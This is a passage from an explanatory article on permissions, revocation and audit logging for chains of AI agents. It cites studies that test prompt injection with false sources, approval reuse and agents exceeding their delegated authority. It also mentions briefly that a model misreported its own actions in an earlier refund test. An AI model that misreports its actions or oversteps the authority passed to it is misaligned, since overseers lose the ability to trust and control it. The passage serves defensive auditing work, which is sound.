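In the main tests, CapLease and an ordinary server database with the same records both prevented every duplicate, so the protection comes from the stored count rather than a special token. The steps took an average of 0.92 milliseconds. The system also has to recognize the same action when its details are written differently, such as "500 euros" and "EUR 500.00". It missed 0.9% of equivalent calls with rules written for each tool, and 13.9% without them.

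The prompt is a poor place to keep this count because the agent's software may shorten old messages or return to an earlier point in the conversation after an error, which could erase the record of the first credit. A click on "approve" in a chat window isn't enough by itself, and Kasselman and colleagues require the agent to tie it to a permission that the authorization server has issued. Yan's experiment showed that people also approve things by mistake. A stored limit at least keeps one mistaken approval from taking effect several times.

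### When access ends during the task

Suppose Ana's question takes ten minutes to answer, and halfway through, her manager moves her to another region. Tallam describes three times when the system could check her permissions. If it checks only at the start, the agent can keep reading her old accounts until it finishes. If it checks at every read, the next search fails, and Ana may get an incomplete answer. If it checks only before delivering the answer, Ana won't see the list, but the agent will have read the data for nothing.

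For customer records, the company should check access at every read and again before delivering the answer. The last check matters because the agent may have read some tickets before Ana moved. If the agent returns a partial answer, it should tell her the list is incomplete.

Short-lived tokens are a common way to end access, but agents can make many calls in a short time. If an agent makes v calls a second and its token remains valid for T seconds after the company withdraws access, it can make up to

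v × T

unauthorized calls. At two calls a second, a token with 15 minutes left allows 1,800. Tallam cites work by Parakhin that limits the number of calls instead. If the agent has to renew its permission after every 20 calls, it can make at most 20 unauthorized ones, however fast it works. A fast agent would have to contact the authorization server more often, which adds some delay.

A chain makes revocation harder. Liu and colleagues require that when Ana's original permission ends, every token derived from it becomes invalid. If the sales agent withdraws only the ticket agent's permission, the ticket agent and any agents after it lose access. But the ticket server needs up-to-date revocation information to enforce this. Asor's proposal lets the server use a stored list of revoked tokens, so it may accept a revoked token until it updates the list. *AGENTCAP* (2026) describes a stricter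 scheme that checks for revocation at every handover, even if an earlier check found the chain valid.

An action may also start just as somebody cancels it. CapLease settles this by recording both events in one database. If the cancellation comes first, the action can't start. If the action has already started, CapLease lets it finish, because stopping halfway could leave it unclear whether the customer had received the credit.

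### What to write down

If a customer later asks who read their complaint, the company needs more than a list of logins. A useful entry for the ticket search could look like this:

```
time:       10:01:07
request:    7F3A
user:       ana
agents:     sales agent -> ticket agent
call:       search_tickets
arguments:  accounts = Ana's 120 accounts, days = 90
rule:       support_tickets, version 12
decision:   allow
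sources:    tickets 88121, 88340, 88402
```

The request number connects this search with every other call the agents made for Ana's question. The rule's version matters because the company may change the rule before anyone investigates. The ticket numbers show which records the agent read, so the company can find answers that relied on them. The log should include refused calls too, since a series of refusals may be the first sign that something is wrong.

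Kasselman and colleagues set a similar minimum that includes the agent, the user, the system, the requested action, the decision and any later revocation. Their list doesn't explicitly require the argument values, the rule or the individual records. Without those, an investigator could see that Ana's agent searched the tickets, but not whose tickets it searched or why the system allowed it.

Ordinary code should write each log entry, because a model's account of its own actions may be wrong, as it was in the refund test described earlier. Each entry can include a fingerprint of the previous one, so that changing or deleting an entry leaves a mismatch. An administrator who can rewrite the entire log can still hide a change unless somebody keeps a copy of the fingerprints elsewhere.

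### Tool-call logs and fuller records

In *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) argue that even a complete log of tool calls misses many failures. Suppose Ana tells the agent to leave out customers with a legal dispute. As the conversation grows, the software replaces the older messages with a summary that omits her instruction. Every later call is permitted and logged, but the log doesn't show why the disputed accounts are on Ana's list.

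Shah and Kathrotia, both at Google, therefore record every movement of information. Their software creates an entry when the agent reads a result, shortens its context, saves something to memory, returns to an earlier state or passes work to another agent. The entries link each piece of text to its source.

In November, they tested this on 240 runs. Half were normal, and the other half contained one of six kinds of fault, with 20 runs of each. The faults included planted instructions with a false source, a summary that dropped a user's instruction, reuse of an approval after a return to an earlier state, and an agent that exceeded the authority passed to it. The table compares four kinds of record:

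| Record | Faults detected | Normal runs wrongly flagged | Faults traced to the right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0.0% | 16.7% |
| Standard activity tracing | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Fuller records, fixed checks only | 91.7% | 0.0% | 91.7% |
| Fuller records, with model checks added | 98.3% | 0.0% | 98.3% |

Shah and Kathrotia designed both the faults and the records, and the records had fields for the same kinds of failure that the test introduced, so a high score was likely. The result doesn't show how many unexpected faults the method would catch in a working company. Shah and Kathrotia say the method needs broader tests with live models.

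The comparison still shows which information helps an investigator. Removing the links between each piece of text and its source cut the share of faults traced to the right step from 98.3% to 48.3%. The share fell to 65.0% without the data on approvals and saved states, and to 83.3% without the comparisons of text before and after a summary. Ana's company could start with the source links, which would also help it find every answer that used a wrongly disclosed ticket.

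The fixed checks took less than a tenth of a millisecond for a typical entry. Entries averaged 524 bytes, so 1,000 of them take up about half a megabyte, not counting any stored copies of the full text. Checking whether a summary has kept the meaning of an instruction takes another model call, which is much slower.

### Telling agents from people

Many companies can't reliably tell whether a person or an agent took an action. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) puts the share at 68%. According to Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?*, the survey covered 228 IT and security professionals in January 2026. Security Point Break's *AI Agent Overload* (2026) describes the 68% as those who couldn't tell the difference "very clearly", so the figure may include companies that can usually tell.

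Aembit's *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (2026) reports that 43% of organizations use shared service accounts for agents and 31% let agents use a person's identity. These setups help explain the problem, because a shared account hides the person behind a call and a borrowed identity hides the agent. Aembit sells software for managing this kind of access and commissioned the survey, which records respondents' opinions of their own companies rather than test results.

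In a separate survey commissioned by another identity company, Strata Identity, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) found that 84% of organizations doubted they could pass an audit of agents' behaviour or access controls. Neither survey measured how many would fail. When shared accounts leave a requester's name out of a company's logs, keeping the logs longer won't recover it.

### The privacy cost of a detailed log

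A log with full arguments and results is another copy of the company's sensitive data. The log of Ana's requests would show which customers might leave and what they had complained about. Somebody who isn't allowed to open the ticket system might be able to read those complaints in the log. It would also reveal a good deal about Ana, such as how often she asks about a particular colleague.

Shah and Kathrotia suggest keeping identifiers and fingerprints in the main log and storing any full text separately, encrypted or with restricted access. An ordinary fingerprint doesn't hide an account number well, because someone could compute the fingerprints of all 40,000 numbers and look for a match. They recommend keyed fingerprints, which nobody can compute without a secret key. Kasselman and colleagues add that systems should log a token's identifier or fingerprint instead of the token itself,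 since a thief could use a token found in a log.

Deciding how long to keep the log is harder. Shah and Kathrotia want to keep the history behind a stored memory for as long as the agent keeps that memory, so that an investigator can trace the memory to its source. If an agent remembers a complaint for years, the company might have to keep the original conversation for as long, which is hard to reconcile with data minimisation. Deleting old memories would let the company delete their history as well.

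For Ana's question, the company could log the ticket numbers and leave the text in the ticket system, where the normal access rules still apply. An investigator with permission could open the tickets. If the company had since deleted a complaint at a customer's request, the log would still show that Ana's agent had read it, but nobody could check what the complaint said.
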